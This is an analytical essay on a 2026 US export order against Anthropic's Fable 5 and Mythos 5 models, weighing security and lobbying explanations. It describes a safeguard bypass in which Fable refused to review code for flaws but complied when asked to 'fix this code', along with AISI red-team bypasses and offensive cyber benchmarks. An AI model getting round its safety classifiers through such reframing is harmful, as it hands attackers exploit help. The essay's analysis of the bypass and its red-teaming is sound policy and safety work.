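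Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick the same day. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked him twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials had requested a voluntary pause, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether other available models had the same ability. Answers about the timing and the pause would settle much of the dispute over June 12.

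### June 26: a partial exemption

In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios reporters saw the letter and described it in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The list covered more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

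Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, while Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

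### June 30: withdrawal, with conditions

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. This step is the best supported, because he announced it himself in a post on X. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the post, in which he cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer.

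Anthropic had agreed to three things, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing the letter that Reuters saw:

- to look for security risks proactively and address them
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Reuters also reported that Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The conditions are broad and extend to models that did not yet exist.

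Anthropic put more weight on the technical repair. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it said the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The company also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, telling officials quickly about serious bypasses, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It called these commitments a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which of them the government had demanded.

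Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access, though it no longer needed a licence.

### What came out afterwards

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. He said the June 12 letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

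This comes from a named official speaking publicly to Congress, so it is better evidence of the government's position than most of the June reporting. It does not contradict the accounts of Jassy's call, which could have prompted the evaluation. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and cited CAISI, whereas Wired's sources had named the NSA. Both may have been involved, but Kessler's reported answer does not establish that CAISI examined the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter.

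Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter of this kind does not need their formal approval. Informal consultation of the sort Wired described could still have taken place.

Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics group has sued the administration for failing to hand over information about how it regulates frontier models. If the group's request covers the June order, the lawsuit could lead to the release of more documents about it.

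### What remains unknown

Nolan's June 14 article leaves open whether Amazon tested Fable unprompted. An unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon said that governments often seek its counsel, which suggests there was a request but doesn't confirm it. Even if officials asked for feedback, they may not have asked Amazon to attack the safeguards.

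The other companies may have told officials that they had independently found the same bypass, or that they had found different ones. They may also have passed on what they had heard from Amazon, or complained about something else. Independent findings would make the technical case much stronger, but second-hand warnings would add very little.

Albergotti's source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan wrote on June 14 that Albergotti had reported such a group had already used Amazon's bypass, but Albergotti's report, as updated on June 13, does not link the group to the bypass. The suspicion may have started with the South Korean company, whose access Anthropic had already cut off. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in the conversations about the bypass and the export controls.

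Neither Kessler's reported testimony nor the published descriptions of Lutnick's letters include test results or a comparison with other models. It is also unclear whether officials had finished a technical evaluation when they set the 90-minute deadline.

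## Testing the security explanation

There is more public evidence about whether officials were right to fear Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than about whether their fear was sincere. Outsiders can check whether the models were dangerous, whether Amazon's finding made them more dangerous, whether the order suited the danger, and whether the danger had fallen by the time Lutnick lifted the order.

### How dangerous the models were

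Most of the numbers come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the company released with the models on June 9. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off to see what the underlying model could do.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and tries to build an attack. Software then checks how many of 16 capabilities it has achieved, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code. Mythos 5 managed to run arbitrary code on more than half of the flaws. In another test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, but Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that an attacker would normally also have to break through.

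The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, ran simulated attacks on computer networks. In its main test, "The Last Ones", the model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

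| Test | What counts as success | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Share of the 16 capabilities achieved | 78% | 69% | 40% | 34% |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% | – |
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% | – |
| The Last Ones | Complete network takeover | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

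Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable public model before Fable, and GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's competing model. Mythos 5 was far ahead of both at building exploits, but only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws.

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders. No model finished a newer one that had antivirus software and other basic protections. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need human help to complete large operations.

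*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a more independent view. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The jump was clear for building exploits but not for finding flaws. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

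The US government has published less. In July, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, released figures for leading American models in a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. On average, the most capable US models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and achieved full code execution on 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws (CAISI, 2026). These averages cover several models, so they support the general concern but don't show how far Mythos stood out.

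The most alarming claim came from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who told a hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, as his source. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported a weaker version for the Associated Press. An unnamed US official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. It is safer to conclude only that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in sensitive systems during an authorised test.

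Officials therefore had good reason to take the models seriously, and had known about these abilities for some time. Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed Commerce on Mythos by April and that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself wrote at the June launch that models of this class could make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper to commit".

### What Amazon's finding added

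Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so the danger from Fable depended on how well its safeguards worked. Katie Moussouris, the security expert whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, described the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Opus and a Mythos model open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked the models to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", and used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the patches.

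Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders fix code and check their fixes every day. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she campaigned against the order.

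Her account of the facts is probably reliable, but "no bypass" goes too far. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for targets. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable wrote exploit code in one case, even though exploit development is among the uses the company intends Fable to block.

How much this helped an attacker depends on what else the attacker could use. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Eight models, including Kimi and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, the order could not keep this ability from China, because a Chinese company already supplied it.

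Officials instead compared models with Mythos. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. On this view, it did not matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same easy bugs, because Amazon had found a hole in the safeguards on a much stronger model.

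Both comparisons can be correct. An open letter from about 100 security professionals argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons. Epoch AI's review gives some support to the claim about finding flaws, but the ExploitBench and Firefox results contradict the claim about weapons. The key question is whether Amazon's trick gave access to the abilities in which Mythos was far ahead. Anthropic says it did not. The reported test could not settle this because it used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find. Nobody has published a better test, which would use the same trick on difficult, undiscovered flaws and compare Fable with GPT-5.5.

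The small hole Amazon found in Fable's safeguards should have done very little to persuade officials that there were larger ones. A trick like Amazon's would almost certainly exist if the safeguards were too weak to stop a serious attacker. But it would probably exist even if they were strong, since no developer can block every borderline request, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

AISI's testers had found a more worrying bypass within a few hours, which made Fable answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic published these interim results on June 9, two days before Jassy called Bessent.

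Other tests were more reassuring. In a bug bounty, outsiders who earn rewards for breaking the safeguards found no universal bypass (one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks) in about 1,000 hours of attempts. However, they spent most of that time attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, and they could not use highly automated methods. Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of fairly simple hacking tasks on Fable, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

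Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A foreign intelligence service can attack them for far longer. This is the strongest technical argument for the government, and it doesn't depend on Amazon. But it doesn't explain why officials acted on June 12 and not at the launch three days earlier. Few of them may have looked closely at the safeguards until Jassy called, but the finding that caught their attention was weaker than evidence Anthropic had already published.

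### Whether the order suited the danger

The order restricted people who were not an obvious threat. It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, while Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, according to Axios. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the order surprised Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a licence even to let AISI's foreign testers keep looking for weaknesses in Fable.

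The order did not restrict Americans. A criminal in Ohio could have used Amazon's trick as easily as one in Romania, and only Anthropic's decision to switch off both models for everyone prevented that.

The government's best reply is that officials were in a hurry and used the authority they had. By their account, persuasion had failed. The June 2 executive order gave them no power to stop a release, but an export letter could take effect the same day and automatically covered foreign staff.

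The worldwide scope is also more defensible than critics allow. A rule that named only hostile countries would not have covered a front company in a friendly one, and officials had just dealt with a South Korean company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so its existing block on China was presumably imperfect. It had also reported large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers.

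This defence is weaker for the restriction on foreign staff. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on June 26, which shows that Commerce could write a narrower rule. Two weeks is a long time to take to correct a hasty error, especially since no public account identifies Anthropic's employees as the danger. Officials may have been waiting for a wider agreement, but in that case they were using the staff restriction as leverage, whatever its original purpose.

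The choice of models is also odd. When the order arrived, Anthropic said access to all its other models would continue, apparently including Mythos Preview. AISI had found Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 about equally capable at hacking, so leaving out Mythos Preview made little sense if the danger was that foreign partners had such a model. If the danger was instead Fable's safeguards, there was little reason to include Mythos 5, which did not have the same safeguards and went only to selected partners.

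A rule that fits its security purpose poorly was not necessarily written in bad faith. Luta Security recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered sharing information about software flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the rules, uses the episode to argue against the June order. But it also shows that officials can write a rule that hurts defenders without meaning to punish anyone.

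### What had changed by June 30

The clearest technical change was Fable's new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to stop Amazon's method. The underlying model was the same. Anthropic said that no one had yet found a universal bypass, but it did not say whether the classifier stopped AISI's method, which had achieved more than Amazon's.

According to Anthropic, CAISI praised both the old and the new safeguards. If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that officials had treated as an emergency, which further complicates the security explanation. CAISI has not published the assessment, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to present it favourably.

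Mythos 5 received no comparable fix. Lutnick allowed it back on June 26 for a list of US organisations, so officials reduced the danger by controlling who had the model. Restricting access is a sensible way to handle a model with few safeguards, but most of the restrictions already existed.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the fix made things worse because Fable now passes more routine coding and debugging to the weaker Opus 4.8. But if Opus can find every flaw in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, then Amazon's finding looks minor, and so does the loss to defenders when Opus does this kind of work. They lose more on harder defensive work, at which Fable is better than Opus.

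The timing of the order's removal modestly supports the security explanation. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and they dropped the order without getting them. After two weeks with Anthropic's engineers, they may have learned that the demand was unrealistic and that the risk was smaller than they had thought. They may also have settled for the promises Anthropic made at the same time, including early access to future models and prompt reports of bypasses. Those promises would help a government that feared attacks, but they could also satisfy one that wanted a defiant company to give way.

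### Sincere belief and sound belief

Officials may have sincerely believed there was a threat even if the evidence for the order was weak. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue comes to be treated as an emergency, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state, and argues that it cannot wait for normal procedures. If the audience accepts this, officials can take measures that people would otherwise reject. The theory concerns how people come to see a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

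The history of Mythos fits this pattern quite well. Officials largely accepted the alarm Anthropic had raised in April, and by June the name alone suggested danger. People familiar with Amazon's call told Axios that the company had gained access to "portions of" the Mythos model that threatened national security. Moussouris described the same research as asking a model to fix code. Both descriptions have some basis, because Fable is Mythos with safeguards. But an official who heard only the first description, on a Thursday night, could have been sincerely frightened by a finding that would look minor on closer reading.

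Securitization theory cannot be used to establish whether officials were sincere, because a cynical official could use the same language to win support for a measure with another purpose, and some emergencies do deserve emergency measures. The officials' behaviour is better evidence. They reportedly asked the NSA for its view before acting, tried to get Fable withdrawn voluntarily, and lifted the order after a technical repair. These actions are easier to explain if at least some officials were truly worried, though they could still have worried more readily because the company was Anthropic.

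### What classified evidence could change

Officials may know things that would change this assessment. The NSA could have tested Fable itself and got much further than Amazon did. Intelligence agencies could have caught a foreign military using accounts in allied countries, which would make a worldwide restriction look far more reasonable.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the lack of evidence about Amazon's finding, because a private company produced the report and Anthropic showed it to an outsider. Comparing Fable with GPT-5.5 and Kimi requires only access to commercial products. If officials made that comparison before June 12, they could describe the result without revealing an intelligence source.

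Officials also choose which secrets to disclose, so a leak that supports their case deserves some suspicion. The official who spoke to Finley is more credible than most in this respect, because the account made Mythos sound less dangerous than Warner had. Warner sees classified material as vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and he took the danger from Mythos seriously. Yet he told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security was behind the order. However, he belongs to the opposing party, and nothing public indicates that he had seen the evaluation Commerce relied on.

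CAISI's report on Kimi K3 shows how much the government can safely publish. It names the tests, gives the scores and the number of attempts, and explains how the simulated network differed from a real one, without explaining how to carry out an attack. Commerce could likewise publish the date of its Fable evaluation, who carried it out, and how Fable performed with and without Amazon's trick, compared with other models on the same tasks. It could withhold unpatched flaws, working bypasses and the identity of intelligence sources from the public, and show them to members of Congress with the necessary clearance. The trick no longer needs to be kept secret, because Moussouris has published the three words and Anthropic has blocked the technique.

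## Testing the lobbying explanation

Commerce restricted Fable 5 the day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the Treasury Secretary about it. That timing makes lobbying a serious explanation for the June order. But companies contact officials all the time, usually without changing anything, so judging this explanation requires knowing how lobbying works and how often it succeeds.

### How lobbying can move a decision

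Officials have time for only a few calls and reports a day, so a company that gets their attention has an advantage before it makes any argument. According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donating helps people get meetings with policymakers. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors, but told only a random selection of the offices about the donations. Senior policymakers in the informed offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that personal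 connections are valuable too, as lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

Companies also have information that officials lack. A developer knows what its model can do before the government does, and a company with good engineers can find weaknesses in someone else's model. Officials who have no time to check a company's claims must decide how much to trust the company.

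One worry is that businesses win by swamping regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is mildly reassuring about public comments, but it tells us little about private phone calls, where other groups can't reply.

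An industry can use campaign money to threaten politicians as well as reward them, since a politician who opposes it may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. A company can also lobby through allies, such as customers, friendly members of Congress and outside experts, whom officials may trust more than the company itself.

### How often it works

Lobbying works less often than its cost might suggest. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relationship between a side's resources and whether it won. Policy on most issues had not changed after four years, so the side that wanted no change usually got its way.

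*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on the chance that Congress would enact an energy policy, but that the average return on that spending was over 130%. Even a tiny change in the odds is valuable when a policy is worth billions, which helps explain why companies still pay for lobbying.

Studies of federal agencies have found mixed evidence that businesses have disproportionate influence on rules. According to a review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign of it, but later ones, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, did find it. The review also cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

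These findings suggest that any one contact is unlikely to change a decision. But they apply poorly to the June order because they come from Congress and open rulemaking, where opponents have months to respond. On June 11 and 12, a few officials made a technical judgement in about a day, and one company's information could matter much more under those conditions. But there is also a selection problem, since we are looking at Jassy's call because an order followed it, and we rarely hear about calls after which nothing happened.

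### Building the record

The first step is to establish when officials made the decision and who took part. The next is to look for earlier contacts between them and companies with an interest in the outcome. For the June order, the most important period runs from Fable's release on June 9 to Lutnick's letter on the afternoon of June 12. The search should also cover late May, when the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls.

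A test of the lobbying explanation can start with the quarterly reports companies file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. These list the amount spent, the lobbyists' names, the issues they lobbied on, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. The reports omit the dates of contacts, the names of the officials contacted and what the company asked for.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | All of 2025 | July–Sept 2025 | Jan–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
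|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | nearly 3 | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | – |
| Google | 16.6 (Alphabet) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Meta | – | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | – | 4.4 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | – |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |

Most of the quarterly figures come from three Axios reports: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's latest total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The annual figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Raw Story, and those for OpenAI and Nvidia from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

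Nvidia's 2026 figures and Microsoft's figure for the first quarter of that year come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight republished Issue One's first-quarter list, and the second-quarter figures are in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

Lobbying totals differ between counts, so mixing them is risky. For April to June, Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for July to September, up 23% on the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million.

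Double counting may be part of the reason. A company's own total is meant to include what it pays outside lobbying firms, which also report those fees. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* therefore uses the larger of the two figures instead of adding them.

The totals are weak evidence about the June order because they cover everything a company lobbies on, including child safety for Meta and tax for Microsoft. Anthropic also outspent OpenAI in the two quarters before and during the dispute, yet Commerce still restricted Anthropic.

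If the White House released its visitor logs, they could add the dates of meetings, but they would not show Jassy's warning, which he gave by phone. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not give the public access to visitor records for the president's own offices. The Act does cover Commerce and the Treasury, so a journalist can request Lutnick's and Bessent's calendars.

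Public comments can't help test this explanation either, because Commerce invited none before it wrote to Anthropic. Nearly all the public evidence about the calls comes from press accounts, which rely mostly on unnamed people from the companies and the administration.

### Money for elections and for the president

The two main AI political networks disagree about regulation. Both use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework to override stricter state laws, while Public First says it wants stronger safeguards.

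Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White, shows that the committee raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million. Most of the money raised came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $50 million between them, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. The committee's original filing for January to March, published by the federal campaign finance regulator (FEC, 2026), shows $25 million in receipts, which matches two gifts of $12.5 million from Andreessen and Horowitz on February 11.

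Public First's funding is harder to trace because its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has announced its own gifts, though. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports two gifts of $20 million each, the second in late July. Citation Needed's *Networks* puts the spending of the affiliated super PACs at $20.8 million.

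*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The condition limits what the gift pays for directly, but the gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

Executives and companies have also given to the president's own causes:

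| Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million |
| MAGA Inc. | Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | $5 million |
| Trump's inaugural fund | Sam Altman | $1 million |
| Trump's inaugural fund | Amazon | $1 million |
| Trump's inaugural fund | Google | $1 million |
| Trump's inaugural fund | Microsoft | $1 million |

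NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* reports the Brockmans' gift. It made up about a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported both gifts connected with Altman. Public Citizen's *Corporations and Billionaires Funnel Millions Into Trump Inauguration Committee* reports Amazon's gift, and GZERO Media reported Google's and Microsoft's.

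These sums make it plausible that donors can get officials to listen to them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and argues that the industry's spending on the incoming administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on political money, and even if it is right, a general pattern of influence would not show who caused a particular order.

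The super PACs are weak evidence that lobbying led to the June order, because they spend on congressional elections and the Commerce Department wrote the letter. The donations to MAGA Inc. have a closer connection to the president. But the largest came from OpenAI's president, and no public account identifies OpenAI as one of the companies that complained about Fable. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit its own new model.

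The committees' power over Congress is also easy to overrate, because backing safe candidates raises a committee's success rate without changing who wins. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modelled, claimed that its side had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

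Most of the Republicans backed by AI committees also lost in November, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Officials in June did not know this, and may have been more impressed by the money then.

### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, its cloud supplier and a rival model maker, and these roles give it conflicting interests.

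As an investor, Amazon had good reason to keep Fable on sale. By November 2024 it had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and anything that made Anthropic's models look unreliable to foreign customers threatened the value of that stake.

Amazon's role as a supplier supports the same conclusion. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, which also sells access to Claude models through its cloud, so Amazon can lose revenue from both when Anthropic takes a model offline. The possible losses are large. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in computing commitments by autumn, although Amazon is only one of several suppliers.

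Amazon makes a rival family of models, Nova, so it could gain from Fable's removal. But Nova was not the most likely substitute for a frontier model, and many customers who lost Fable would have turned to OpenAI or Google. Amazon might have recovered a little of that business through OpenAI, which signed a $38 billion cloud contract with it in November 2025.

Amazon also has reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. It sells cloud services to federal agencies, including intelligence agencies, and the government has an antitrust case against it. Public Citizen's *Banquet of Greed* lists that case among the matters involving the government and donors to Trump's White House ballroom. Amazon may therefore want to look helpful on security, even if that hurts one of its investments. If officials had asked for its opinion of Fable, as one unnamed source claimed, holding back a bypass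 that its own researchers had found would have been awkward.

The same motive has an innocent version. Amazon's cloud holds other companies' data, so it could lose customers if criminals used Fable in attacks. If Amazon had kept quiet and an attack had followed, it would have shared the blame.

On balance, a total shutdown was against Amazon's financial interests. This is evidence that Amazon didn't seek the order, though it may have wanted a quick fix and not expected officials to go so far.

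### A warning or lobbying?

Even an accurate warning can count as lobbying if it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. Distinguishing accurate warnings from other lobbying is still useful, because a government that acts on a sound warning has done its job, even if the company also benefits.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether the company requested a particular remedy. Nobody has reported that Amazon asked for export controls, or even for Fable's withdrawal. A document in which Amazon proposed either one would make the lobbying explanation much stronger.

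It also matters whether Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to fix the problem. People familiar with Amazon said it told Anthropic first, as responsible researchers normally do. But Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. People who report software flaws commonly give the maker weeks or months to fix them, although there is less agreement about how to report a bypass in an AI model already in public use.

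A true report can mislead if it leaves out facts that make the finding less alarming. The most important such fact here was that weaker models could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris says Amazon's researchers had also tested Anthropic's Opus, so they probably had part of this comparison, but we do not know whether Jassy mentioned it. He reportedly said he was worried about all developers' frontier models, which suggests he was not trying to single out Anthropic, though this account comes from Amazon's side.

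On this evidence, the call looks more like a warning than a request for a favour. Axios did not name the other five or more companies, so their motives are harder to judge. The case for lobbying would be stronger if they included OpenAI or Google, which had more to gain from Fable's removal, and weaker if they were banks or cloud customers with no competing model.

Even an honest warning can succeed because of who gives it. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a more worrying bypass than Amazon's, and Anthropic published the interim results on June 9. No public account suggests that they alarmed the White House. On June 11, the head of Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, described its weaker finding to a cabinet secretary, and officials acted within about a day.

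The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic put the British result in a long technical document beside more reassuring tests, and Amazon's technique was simpler to use. It is still probably the best evidence that Amazon's access made a difference, since officials seem to have responded at least as much to who reported the finding as to the finding itself. That supports a limited form of the lobbying explanation, in which an interested company supplied the case and got officials to hear it, whether or not Amazon wanted the outcome.

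Officials had reportedly considered export controls before Fable came out, so the call may only have brought forward an order that was already likely.

### Anthropic's campaign to lift the order

Anthropic lobbied too, and more openly. It spent nearly $2 million between April and June, then its highest quarterly total, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury, according to Axios. All three were involved in the June order. However, a quarterly report does not separate lobbying in the ten weeks before the order from lobbying in the 18 days it was in force.

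The issues listed in the second-quarter report do not settle this either. They include export controls, but Axios found that the first-quarter list did too, before anyone had applied such controls to an Anthropic model. The entry could refer to chip controls, which Anthropic has long wanted to tighten. The first-quarter list also included supply chain risk and military procurement, the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

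Anthropic used most of the methods described above. Amodei had access to Lutnick, senior technical staff took the company's information to officials, and Moussouris made the case in public. Security experts and members of Congress wrote letters that helped Anthropic's cause, but there is no public evidence that the company organised the letters.

The order lasted 18 days. If Amazon's call beforehand is enough to conclude that Amazon caused the order, then Anthropic's lobbying is enough to conclude that Anthropic ended it. The evidence that Anthropic influenced the government is stronger, because we know what the company wanted, that it asked for it repeatedly, and that it got most of it. But Anthropic also built a new classifier and promised to cooperate on future models, so officials who cared only about security also had reason to relent.

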